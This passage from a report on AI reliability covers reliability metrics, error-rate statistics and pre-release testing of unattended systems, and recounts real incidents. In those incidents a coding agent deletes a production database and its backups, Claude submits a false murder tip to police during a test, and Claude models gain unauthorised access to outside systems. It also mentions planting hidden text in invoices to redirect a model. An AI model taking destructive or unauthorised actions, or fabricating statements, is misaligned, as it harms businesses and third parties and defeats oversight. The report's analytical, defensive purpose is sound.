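The lasting damage is less clear. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. A short news item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, says the data was eventually recovered, but warns that some details come from the agent's own explanation. A model's explanation of its own actions is newly generated text and may not describe the real cause.

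### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, filled in the tip form and submitted it. The tip said the writer recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

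Claude's instructions, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A person overseeing the test would have recognised without being told that a murder tip line was off limits.

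Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the event. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The police had not noticed the tip themselves. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it among the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept a false statement out of a murder investigation, but it also removed the best chance of someone outside Anthropic discovering the problem. A detective who followed up the tip might have traced it within days.

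Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The evidence had been in its logs all along, so better record-keeping would not have shortened the delay; a person or program had to review the logs.

### What do these cases have in common?

In each case, the system carried on when a careful person would have stopped. The VA program judged a contract without any information about it. Claude supplied a sighting to complete a form, and the PocketOS agent responded to a login problem with a deletion. The false news summaries are a weaker example, because the original alerts contained enough information and the model condensed it wrongly. Still, the feature could not hold back a doubtful summary, so the phone displayed whatever the model wrote.

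The software that received the output didn't reject it, either. A contract value of $34 million is a valid number, a false headline is a valid sentence, and Railway treated the deletion as a valid request. The exception was the police spam filter, which blocked the tip without alerting anyone who could correct the cause.

In three of the cases, the people best able to recognise the error were outside the process: the staff who knew what a contract was for, the BBC's editors and the Philadelphia police. The organisations running the systems knew less about the subject and had no routine for sending the output to someone who knew more.

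How long a failure took to discover was a poor guide to how much harm it did. The PocketOS deletion was discovered fastest, yet it shut down a business for more than a day. The police tip went undiscovered for more than two months and, as far as anyone has reported, never reached an investigator.

Four well-publicised cases can't show that these are the usual causes of failure. Journalists and companies are more likely to report a deleted database than 250 slightly wrong invoices.

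### Why can't incident reports give a failure rate?

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the total number of attempts. Incident reports record some of the failures but almost never the number of attempts. In the month that PocketOS lost its database, one such deletion would mean a failure rate of one in a million if coding agents carried out a million similar tasks, but one in a thousand if they carried out a thousand, and the reports don't indicate which is closer.

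The count of failures is also incomplete, because silent failures enter it only after someone finds them. Incident collections also repeat the press's errors and reflect its interests. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a news article that dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although April 25 was a Saturday. A rising number of entries could mean that systems are failing more often, that more people are using them, or that more journalists are interested.

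Incident reports rarely state how many transcripts were searched, and even when they do, the count of incidents may be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

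Three incidents in 141,000 is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, a rate roughly 2,500 times lower. The incidents are nearly the same, but the larger collection includes many transcripts in which this kind of failure could hardly have occurred. The size of the smaller collection is closer to the number of times the failure could have occurred, although it covers only security tests that ran without the safeguards of released models. A company can't use either rate to work out how often its invoice job records the wrong amount, so it has to count the errors in its own invoices.

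## How is reliability measured?

An error rate is an average, and two systems with the same rate may need to be handled differently. Suppose two invoice systems each record 90% of amounts correctly. One misreads every handwritten invoice and no printed ones. The other misreads a random tenth, and would misread a different tenth if it ran again. A live user can retry or correct a bad answer from either system, but an overnight job gets one attempt before the amount goes into the ledger. With the first system, the company can send handwritten invoices to a clerk, but the second system's errors are random, so the company can't tell which invoices to send.

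Real agents show both patterns. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports a GPT-5 agent's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

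### What must a reliability claim state?

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it states what counts as a failure, the operating envelope and the evidence. The *operating envelope* is the inputs, tools and conditions for which a company has tested and approved a system. For the invoice job, a usable claim might be that the system records the wrong amount on fewer than one in 200 English-language PDF invoices from existing suppliers, based on a test of 2,000 March invoices with the current model and prompt.

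Pan, Hong and Xie count unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures, even if the final answer is right. They count it as a success when a system notices that it lacks information and passes the case to a person. A system that sent every invoice to a person would then never fail, so the company also has to state how many cases the system escalates.

Evidence of reliability applies only to the configuration that produced it. After a change to the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow, the company has to retest whatever the change affects.

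Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition doesn't yet fit general-purpose agents, because nobody can list the tasks they will face and people disagree about what counts as a failure. They measure several kinds of behaviour instead. A narrow batch job largely avoids the problem, because its owner can describe the inputs and define a correct record.

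### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

*Consistency* means getting the same result when the same task runs again. The main measure is outcome consistency:

Outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The score is 0, the lowest possible value, when p is 0.5. It rises to 0.8², or 0.64, when p is 0.9, and to 1 when p is 1. A test with one task at each of these three values of p would average about 0.55. A task that always fails also scores 1, because its outcome never changes.

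An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The corrected formula gives 0.36 to a task that succeeds in four runs out of five. The score is still too high for unpredictable systems when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each run will score 0.2 on average, because chance often produces more of one result than the other.

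The researchers also measure whether an agent takes the same kinds of action each time, in the same order and at a similar cost. These measures matter to a company that has to audit the steps or budget for them, but an invoice clerk would care mainly about the outcome.

*Robustness* is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The researchers reworded the instructions, added typos and abbreviations, and changed data formats, such as 14:00 to 2:00 PM. They also made tools fail on purpose, which is called *fault injection*. A robust agent might retry a failed search or report that a source was unavailable, while a brittle one might treat a server error as "no results found" or make up the missing data.

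Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, and most models scored close to 1. But the test was milder than the 20% rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself makes up to three recovery attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. That leaves the agent to handle about 10% of the faults, or 2% of all calls. Only a tenth of the injected faults are truncated, malformed or empty responses, which can pass for real data, though a fault of this kind led Wu's assistant to invent an industry crisis.

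*Predictability* is how well an agent's confidence predicts its failures. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *Calibration* measures how closely these ratings match the results. If an agent is well calibrated, the answers it rates at 80 are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score about 0.5.

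An invoice system that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every invoice is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which invoices to check. The overall predictability score reflects both calibration and how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

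*Safety* here means limited harm when an agent breaks a rule, for example by refunding too much. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A model judge finds the violations and rates their severity, which the formula weights from 0.25 for the mildest to 1 for the worst.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate hard limit and leave it out of the overall reliability score, because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. For example, if an agent scores 0.80 on the other three dimensions and causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks, including its safety score of 0.99 would raise its overall score to about 0.85.

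The separate score can also hide a catastrophe, because one worst-case violation in 100 tasks gives 0.99, the same score as four of the mildest violations. If a system can delete a database, its owner needs to look at the worst violations one by one.

### Did reliability improve with accuracy?

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, with randomness turned down where the model allowed it.

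Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, gives scores averaged across both benchmarks. The table compares the dashboard's least and most accurate agents.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
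| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination (part of predictability) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Safety (not in the overall score) | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Predictability accounts for about four fifths of the difference in overall reliability, and much of that may come from accuracy itself. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.32 at the lower accuracy and 0.83 at the higher one, without predicting its own failures any better. The discrimination scores fit this explanation, since both are close to what guessing would produce. Some agents do better, including the one with the highest overall reliability (0.87), which has a discrimination score of 0.75.

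The flat consistency scores are harder to interpret. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists the same outcome consistency, 0.84, for the most accurate agent (79.2% accuracy) and the least accurate (12.9%). The least accurate agent is consistent mostly because it fails so often. If an agent improved from always failing to always succeeding, its outcome consistency would not change. So part of the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy follows from how the researchers define reliability.

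Comparing two fairly capable models avoids most of this problem. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages show that accuracy on τ-bench rose from 60.3% to 79.5% between the two models, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. Other measures improved more, with discrimination rising from 0.57 to 0.72 and overall reliability from 0.81 to 0.89. On GAIA, however, the researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

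Safety did improve over the longer period. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page implies that this 2024 model broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 6.4% for GPT-5.5. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 5.1%, but the percentages suggest 78 runs per model, which would make the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 a single run. GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.96, yet its 6.4% violation rate is still high for an unattended system. Across all the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

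One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a good enough model will be reliable anyway, since a system that is always right is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger for narrow jobs. An invoice system that is right 99.5% of the time can't score below 0.98 on outcome consistency, so the score adds little information. Its owner would benefit more from knowing which invoices fail and how much each failure costs.

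The experiment also has limits that affect how widely its results apply. It used only one set of surrounding software per benchmark, and other software could give different results. The low randomness setting may make some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. Companies have released stronger models since May 2026.

### How often does every run succeed?

A system that fails a task on every run still scores well on outcome consistency, but a company wants repeated success. *Pass^k* is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, it equals pᵏ. At 90% per run, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

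Pass@k looks similar, but it is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same task and eight runs, that chance is almost 100%. Pass@k suits a user who can generate eight drafts and keep the best, but not an unattended system, where nobody is there to choose between the runs.

On a benchmark, pass^k also shows whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. For example, if 100 tasks have an average success rate of 90%, pass^8 is 43% when every task succeeds 90% of the time, but 90% when 90 tasks always succeed and ten always fail. In the second case, the company can try to keep those ten tasks out of the operating envelope.

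Early results from τ-bench's online shop tasks lie between these extremes. According to the newsletter article *build for reliability*, the best agents succeeded on fewer than 50% of tasks in a single run and on fewer than 25% in all eight runs. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the agents would have completed only 0.4% of tasks in all eight runs. A score near 25% therefore means that the agents could do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. These agents are now old, but the same comparison works for any model.

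Pass^k is most useful for a job that repeats. A nightly report that succeeds 99.9% of the time has about a 69% chance of getting through a year without a failure, assuming the nights are independent. For a nightly job that processes 50,000 different invoices, the number of errors and their cost are more useful measures, because a night without any errors is too much to expect.

### How do errors add up over many steps?

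The same multiplication applies within a single run. If a background agent has to complete 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The table shows how quickly the rate drops as tasks get longer.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

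To reach 99% over 20 steps, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.95% per step.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that one failed step ruins the task. Either assumption can be wrong. A coding agent that makes a mistake may see a test fail and correct it. If it repairs half of its mistakes, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and 20 steps succeed about 90% of the time. If it repairs nine out of ten, they succeed 98% of the time. The agent can't repair silent failures this way because it doesn't detect them.

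The result also changes when failures share a cause. Suppose the 1% failure rate comes entirely from blurred scans, and a blurred scan makes all 20 steps fail. Then 99% of tasks succeed. If instead no two failures ever occur in the same run, 80% of tasks succeed. Without recovery, the true figure must lie between 80% and 99%, so the 82% estimate, which assumes independent failures, is close to the worst case. Pan, Hong and Xie warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently, and they cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

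The document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues allows a rough check of whether errors are independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 6.5% risk of a severe drop on the first of ten round trips. If every round trip had carried that same risk independently, about 49% of its runs would have had a severe drop, but only 38% did. Some documents were probably harder than others, so severe errors were concentrated in fewer runs.

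### From usually succeeding to nearly always succeeding

METR's measurements show how much shorter tasks have to be when a company needs a higher success rate. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects it to complete at a given success rate. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *tdko's Shortform* lists METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Requiring the higher success rate therefore cut the task length by more than four fifths.

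METR (2026) gives a formula for other success rates:

Horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two GPT-5 figures imply a β of about 0.81. With that value, the formula gives a horizon of roughly nine minutes at 90% success and half a minute at 99%.

These last two numbers are extrapolations, and the 99% one is especially doubtful. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking them two minutes. METR's curve assumes that difficulty increases steadily, so its estimates of horizons in that range, including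 GPT-5's 25 minutes, can be wrong.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models handle much longer tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If so, the length of task a model can handle nearly every time will keep rising but remain far below its headline figure.

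*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. It uses "reliability" differently from Rabanser and colleagues, which explains the apparent contradiction between them. When an agent completes more tasks because it recovers from more of its errors, Rabanser and colleagues count the improvement mostly as accuracy.

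A fixed success rate also leaves out how often people fail. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead uses the longest tasks on which a model succeeds more often than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The testers knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day, so a model that beats them may still do worse than experienced staff. For the invoice job, the fairest comparison is with the accounts department's own error rate. If its clerks record 1% of amounts wrongly, a system that gets 0.5% wrong halves the number of errors, which is an improvement if its mistakes are no more expensive or harder to find.

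## What can testing before release show?

A company that plans to process its invoices with a model needs to know the system's error rate before the first live run, because no user will be there to notice early errors. It can test some parts of the system on every input they could receive, but not the part that reads documents, so it cannot literally follow the common advice to test unattended systems exhaustively.

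### Which parts can a company test exhaustively?

Suppose invoices differed in only 20 ways, such as language, currency, layout and scan quality, with five options for each. There would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. Running each one once, at 50,000 a night, would take about five million years. Real invoices differ in many more ways, and the model may also produce a different result from the same invoice the next time.

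The software around the model has far fewer possible states than the model itself. If the model has to return six fields, and each can arrive valid, missing or malformed, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. A program can send all of them to the receiving code in seconds and confirm that the code accepts only complete, valid records. The company can also try every function the system's login gives access to and confirm that the forbidden ones fail. If the system uses five outside services, and each can fail in four ways, testing every fault takes 20 tests. Each test should end in the planned fallback, such as holding the invoice until morning.

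Simple tests like these can prevent serious failures. At PocketOS, testing the agent's credential on a disposable copy of the system could have revealed that the agent could use it to delete storage volumes without confirmation. Testers also need to break something on purpose now and then to make sure that a check can fail. The 67 empty checks in Wu's assistant passed for months because nobody had done this.

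Even these finite parts produce too many combinations to test in full. An agent with 12 permitted actions and 20 steps has 12²⁰ possible sequences, or nearly four billion trillion. The company can test the limits on each action but only a sample of the sequences. The 729 format tests also would not catch a misread amount.

Exhaustive testing is therefore a reasonable demand for formats, permissions and error branches. For everything else, the company has to choose which cases to test and work out how much the results prove.

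### Listing what can go wrong

Engineers often start with *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a list of the ways a system can fail, with the causes and consequences of each. Pan, Hong and Xie adapt the method to AI by listing the signals that would reveal each failure and the controls that could limit it. A short version for the invoice system might look like this:

| Failure | Possible cause | Severity | Who might notice | Test before release |
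|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | Blurred scan, unusual number format | Usually low | The supplier, if underpaid | Compare with known amounts |
| Invoice paid twice | Supplier sends it again under a new file name | Medium | Whoever checks the supplier's statement | Submit duplicates |
| Invoice lost | Software treats a timeout as "no invoice" | Medium | The supplier, after the due date | Make each service fail |
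| Payment to a fraudster | Forged invoice with new bank details | High | The real supplier, weeks later | Submit forgeries |

Traditional FMEA scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores. This can rank a common minor failure above a rare catastrophic one. For example, a minor failure with scores of 3, 5 and 4 gets 60 points, while a catastrophic one with scores of 10, 1 and 2 gets 20. The company should therefore review the most severe failures separately, however unlikely they seem.

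The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists factors that make harm more likely. Two of them apply to many unattended systems, whose outputs trigger actions without human oversight and are too numerous to review thoroughly.

The guidelines also cover a similar system at CREX, a startup that uses AI to estimate carbon emissions from hotels' invoices, purchase records and electricity bills. CREX was mainly concerned about wrong figures, but it also worried that someone might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions. An accounts department faces the same risk of manipulation because outsiders write the documents that its system reads.

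### Building a reference set

The next step is to build a *reference set*, a collection of inputs with known correct outputs. The company could draw 3,000 invoices at random from the past year, so that the set includes some from the December rush and some from quiet months.

Two people should read each original invoice and settle any disagreements to produce the answer key, because the accounts database contains mistakes. If clerks record 1% of amounts wrongly, about 30 of the 3,000 recorded amounts are wrong, and a system that read every invoice perfectly would appear to make that many errors. The two readers should also look for invoices that staff rejected or disputed, since these may be missing from the database and are probably harder than average.

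Developers need some invoices for improving the prompt and others that they don't look at until the final test. If they keep adjusting the prompt to handle the same 3,000 invoices they test it on, the score will overstate how well the system handles new ones.

IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the risk is higher. Sets of this size are good for finding common faults. If a system fails on 10% of invoices, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one failure. But 50 clean results are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

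### How much does a clean test prove?

If a system fails on a share p of its inputs, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. For small values of p, that happens when n × p is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n, after n representative tests with no failures

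With 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were above 1%, 300 tests would all come back clean less than 5% of the time. A rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 errors in 100,000 invoices, or 500 in one night's work. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

Most tests find some errors, which raises the bound:

| Errors found | Upper bound after 300 tests | Upper bound after 3,000 tests |
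|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

A company that tests 2,000 invoices can claim an error rate below one in 200 only if it finds no more than four errors. Ten errors would give a measured rate of one in 200, but the true rate could easily be higher.

The bound also applies only to the whole mixture of invoices. If 60 of the 3,000 are handwritten and the system reads all 60 correctly, the bound for handwritten invoices is still about 5%.

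If a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, 10,000 random tests have only a 63% chance of including it. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests, and 99.99% takes about 92,000. Published guidance sometimes understates these numbers. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing company Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are needed to catch such a failure with 99.99% confidence, and IMDA repeats the figure. The higher numbers strengthen his main point that brute-force testing is impractical for rare failures.

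Testing before release cannot realistically show that the rarest and most severe failures are rare enough. If a company can tolerate paying a fraudster only once in a million invoices, it would need about three million tests without a failure to show that its system meets that limit. Confirming every change of bank details with the supplier would be much easier.

### Adding rare and synthetic cases

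A random sample of past invoices will contain few unusual ones, so testers add more by hand or generate them. In the Singapore pilot described in the foundation's report, the testing company Resaro introduced missing values, numerical errors and logical errors into 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant. Guardrails AI invented different kinds of users for Changi Airport's chatbot, then had people and models write many questions that such users might ask, a method called *simulation testing*.

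For the invoice system, testers might change decimal points to commas, put two currencies on one page or turn an invoice into a credit note. They might also hide text in the document telling the model to use a different bank account. One failure is enough to reveal a fault, which the developers can then fix.

A test result with no errors is harder to interpret, because the 3/n rule assumes the tests are a random sample of the work the system will do. Suppose 2% of real invoices are handwritten, and the system misreads 20% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Its real error rate is about 0.5%. A reference set without handwritten invoices would give an estimate of 0.1%, and one in which half were handwritten would give about 10%. If the company knows the real shares, it can measure each group separately and weight the results. It can't do this for invoices that a model invented, because nobody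 knows how often similar ones will arrive.

Synthetic cases are often not independent either. If a company makes 30 variations of each of 100 real invoices, it has 3,000 test cases, but all 30 variations of an invoice may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 3,000 cases provide only as much information as 100 independent tests, so if none fail, the upper bound on the error rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. The company should therefore report synthetic results separately and exclude them from the error rate calculation.

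### Breaking the tools and repeating the runs

Testers also inject faults into the software that the invoice system depends on, such as the supplier database. Pan, Hong and Xie include crashes, omissions and wrong values in their list of faults to test agents with. They also cite experiments that simulated network failures and found that reliability depends on the software around an agent as well as on the model.

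If the supplier database crashes or doesn't answer, the invoice system should hold the invoice and raise an alarm. A bad system might instead treat the supplier as new and create a record for it. A wrong value is harder to detect. If the database returns a different supplier with a similar name, the record looks normal, and the system can catch the mistake only by checking something else, such as the tax number on the invoice. Testers can try crashes and timeouts on every service, but there are too many possible wrong values to try them all.

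The company also has to repeat some tests. IMDA recommends looking at the worst run as well as the average. If repeating everything is too expensive, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating a smaller part, such as cases with borderline results. The company might test with all 3,000 invoices once and with 300 of them five times, to see whether the same ones keep failing.

Repeated runs don't count as new cases in the 3/n rule. Reading 300 invoices ten times produces 3,000 results, but if none of the 300 has an unusual layout that the system can't handle, all ten runs will miss the problem.

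### Trying the system on live work

In a *shadow run*, a system processes real inputs, but the company keeps using its current process and doesn't act on the system's outputs. For example, a model could read the same invoices as the clerks for ten nights and write its answers to a separate table that the payment software can't reach. This tests the system on current invoices, under the bad scans and software faults of an ordinary week.

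The system's output can be compared with the clerks' records, but both contain mistakes. If the clerks get 1% of amounts wrong and the system gets 0.5% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 1.5% of invoices, or 750 a night. The company doesn't need to settle all of these. It could take a random sample of 3,000 invoices, which would contain about 45 disagreements, and check those against the originals. It should also check some of the invoices on which the records agree, because a blurred digit can mislead a clerk and a model in the same way.

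A shadow run represents real work better than any archive, but only for the period it covers. A run over ten nights in March won't include the end of the financial year, a new tax rate or a supplier changing its invoice software in June.

Background agents are harder to test this way, because each step depends on what earlier steps changed. If an agent merges two customer records and the company discards the merge, the agent's next step starts from a database that still contains both. The company can give the agent a copy of the database to change, but over time the copy will differ from the real one. The company also has to make sure that the agent can't reach anything outside the copy. Claude's false murder tip, for example, came from an internal test with live internet access.

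### When is a result good enough?

The company should write down its release threshold before the first test, even though it applies the threshold last. IMDA recommends this order so that people decide what they would accept before they see the results, and don't change the threshold to fit them. They can still revise it for a good reason, such as an added safeguard later in the process.

Some thresholds are comparative. A new system might have to do at least as well as the people who do the job now, the previous version or similar products. Other thresholds are *hard gates*, which the system must meet regardless of its average score, usually because a failure would be severe or irreversible.

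The invoice company might set these conditions:

- The 95% upper bound on wrong amounts is below the clerks' error rate of 1%.
- No forged invoice in the test changes a supplier's bank details.
- Every simulated crash or timeout ends with the invoice on hold and an alarm.

With 3,000 invoices, the first condition allows up to 20 errors. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would make about 15 on average and pass about 92% of the time. With only 300 invoices, the same condition allows no errors, and this system would pass only 22% of the time. Small tests can therefore reject good systems as well as fail to detect bad ones.

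The right threshold depends heavily on what the tests contain. If the invoice system were right only 95% of the time, it would record 2,500 wrong amounts a night. Litmus, a service that Singapore's government agencies use to test their AI applications, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, but its prompts try to provoke bad answers, so a 5% failure rate on its tests doesn't predict a 5% failure rate in ordinary use. Even on these tests, according to IMDA, a single failure on a high-stakes topic calls for investigation, whatever the overall score.

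### What did Singapore's pilot find?

Few companies publish how they test their AI systems, which makes Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot useful. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, ran the pilot between February and May 2025. It matched 16 specialist testing firms with organisations that had 17 generative AI applications between them, including a hospital's report summariser, a bank's email generator and an airport chatbot.

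The tests were mostly much smaller than the 3/n rule would require to show a low error rate. According to the AI Verify Foundation, most testers used a few hundred cases, although two used tens of thousands or more. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and much of that time went into deciding what to test and how.

The main obstacles seem to have been test data and experts' time rather than computing costs. In 13 of the 17 cases, participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Old records needed new labels, and privacy rules sometimes kept testers from seeing the data at all. Public test sets were little help in testing accuracy because they don't contain a company's own documents and rules. Participants also underestimated how much of subject experts' time they would need to choose the risks, label the data and check the automatic graders.

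The pilot provides little direct evidence about unattended systems. Twelve of the 17 applications had a person in the loop, and the other five still had considerable human involvement outside the immediate workflow. Only three used a model to direct an agent's steps. The organisers didn't ask for the test results, so the pilot can't show how reliable the applications were or whether testing improved them.

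The pilot mostly tested applications after release. Sixteen of the 17 were already live, seven of them in beta or with selected users. Some may have had other tests earlier, but their owners were still working out what to measure after people had begun to use them.

IMDA and the foundation made the programme permanent in July 2025. According to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, each project now lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report. Completing a project doesn't give an application regulatory approval.

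### Right answers from wrong facts

The pilot application most like the invoice system came from Changi General Hospital in Singapore. It used a Claude model to read reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extract the key facts and apply American guidelines to recommend when the patient should have the next examination. The hospital wanted to use it widely without having a person check every summary.

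The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consulting company SoftServe tested the application. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, with correct answers written by its experts. SoftServe's scripts compared eight facts from each report, such as the number and size of the polyps, and then the recommendations, with the experts' version. They also checked whether the application's answers were consistent with each other. For example, if it found no adenomas (a type of polyp), it shouldn't report the size of the largest one.

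The recommendation was sometimes right even though the facts were wrong, because the guidelines use several criteria and one wrong fact doesn't always change the outcome. SoftServe also suspected that the hospital's prompt might fit the test reports too closely, but didn't investigate this further.

A test of the recommendations alone would have counted these cases as successes, although the same misreading could lead to wrong advice for another patient. The invoice system can also make the right decision by luck. If it reads $13,400 as $14,300 and the company holds every invoice above $10,000 for approval, the system will still correctly hold the invoice. Testers would find the error only by comparing the amount the system read with the amount on the invoice.

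The scripts had gaps too, because SoftServe had not programmed some of the guidelines' unusual cases. An automatic test can therefore mark a correct answer as wrong, so someone has to read the failures before attributing them to the model.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, but they concluded that 100 documents were too few to capture the variety of real reports and suggested validating 1,000. Under the 3/n rule, finding no errors in 1,000 documents would lower the upper bound on the error rate from 3% to 0.3%. For a hospital that wants to stop checking every summary, even 0.3% may be too high if the errors include missed follow-up examinations.

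### What do the official guides ask of testers?

The Starter Kit draws on the pilot and divides testing into three steps: identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, run the tests, and analyse the results. It covers inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts. IMDA asks testers to start with the output of the whole application and then examine its parts, since an application can give a correct answer even when one of its parts is faulty, as happened at the hospital.

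Testing can measure two kinds of accuracy that a single score would blur together. *Precision* is the share of the system's statements that are correct, and *completeness* is the share of the required information that it provides. If an invoice has ten line items and the system returns eight of them correctly and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its completeness is 80%. In an unattended job, the two missing items may be left out of the accounts without anyone noticing.

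The Starter Kit is less useful for background agents, because its detailed instructions on accuracy cover systems that answer questions or summarise documents. IMDA describes agents as an area for future work.

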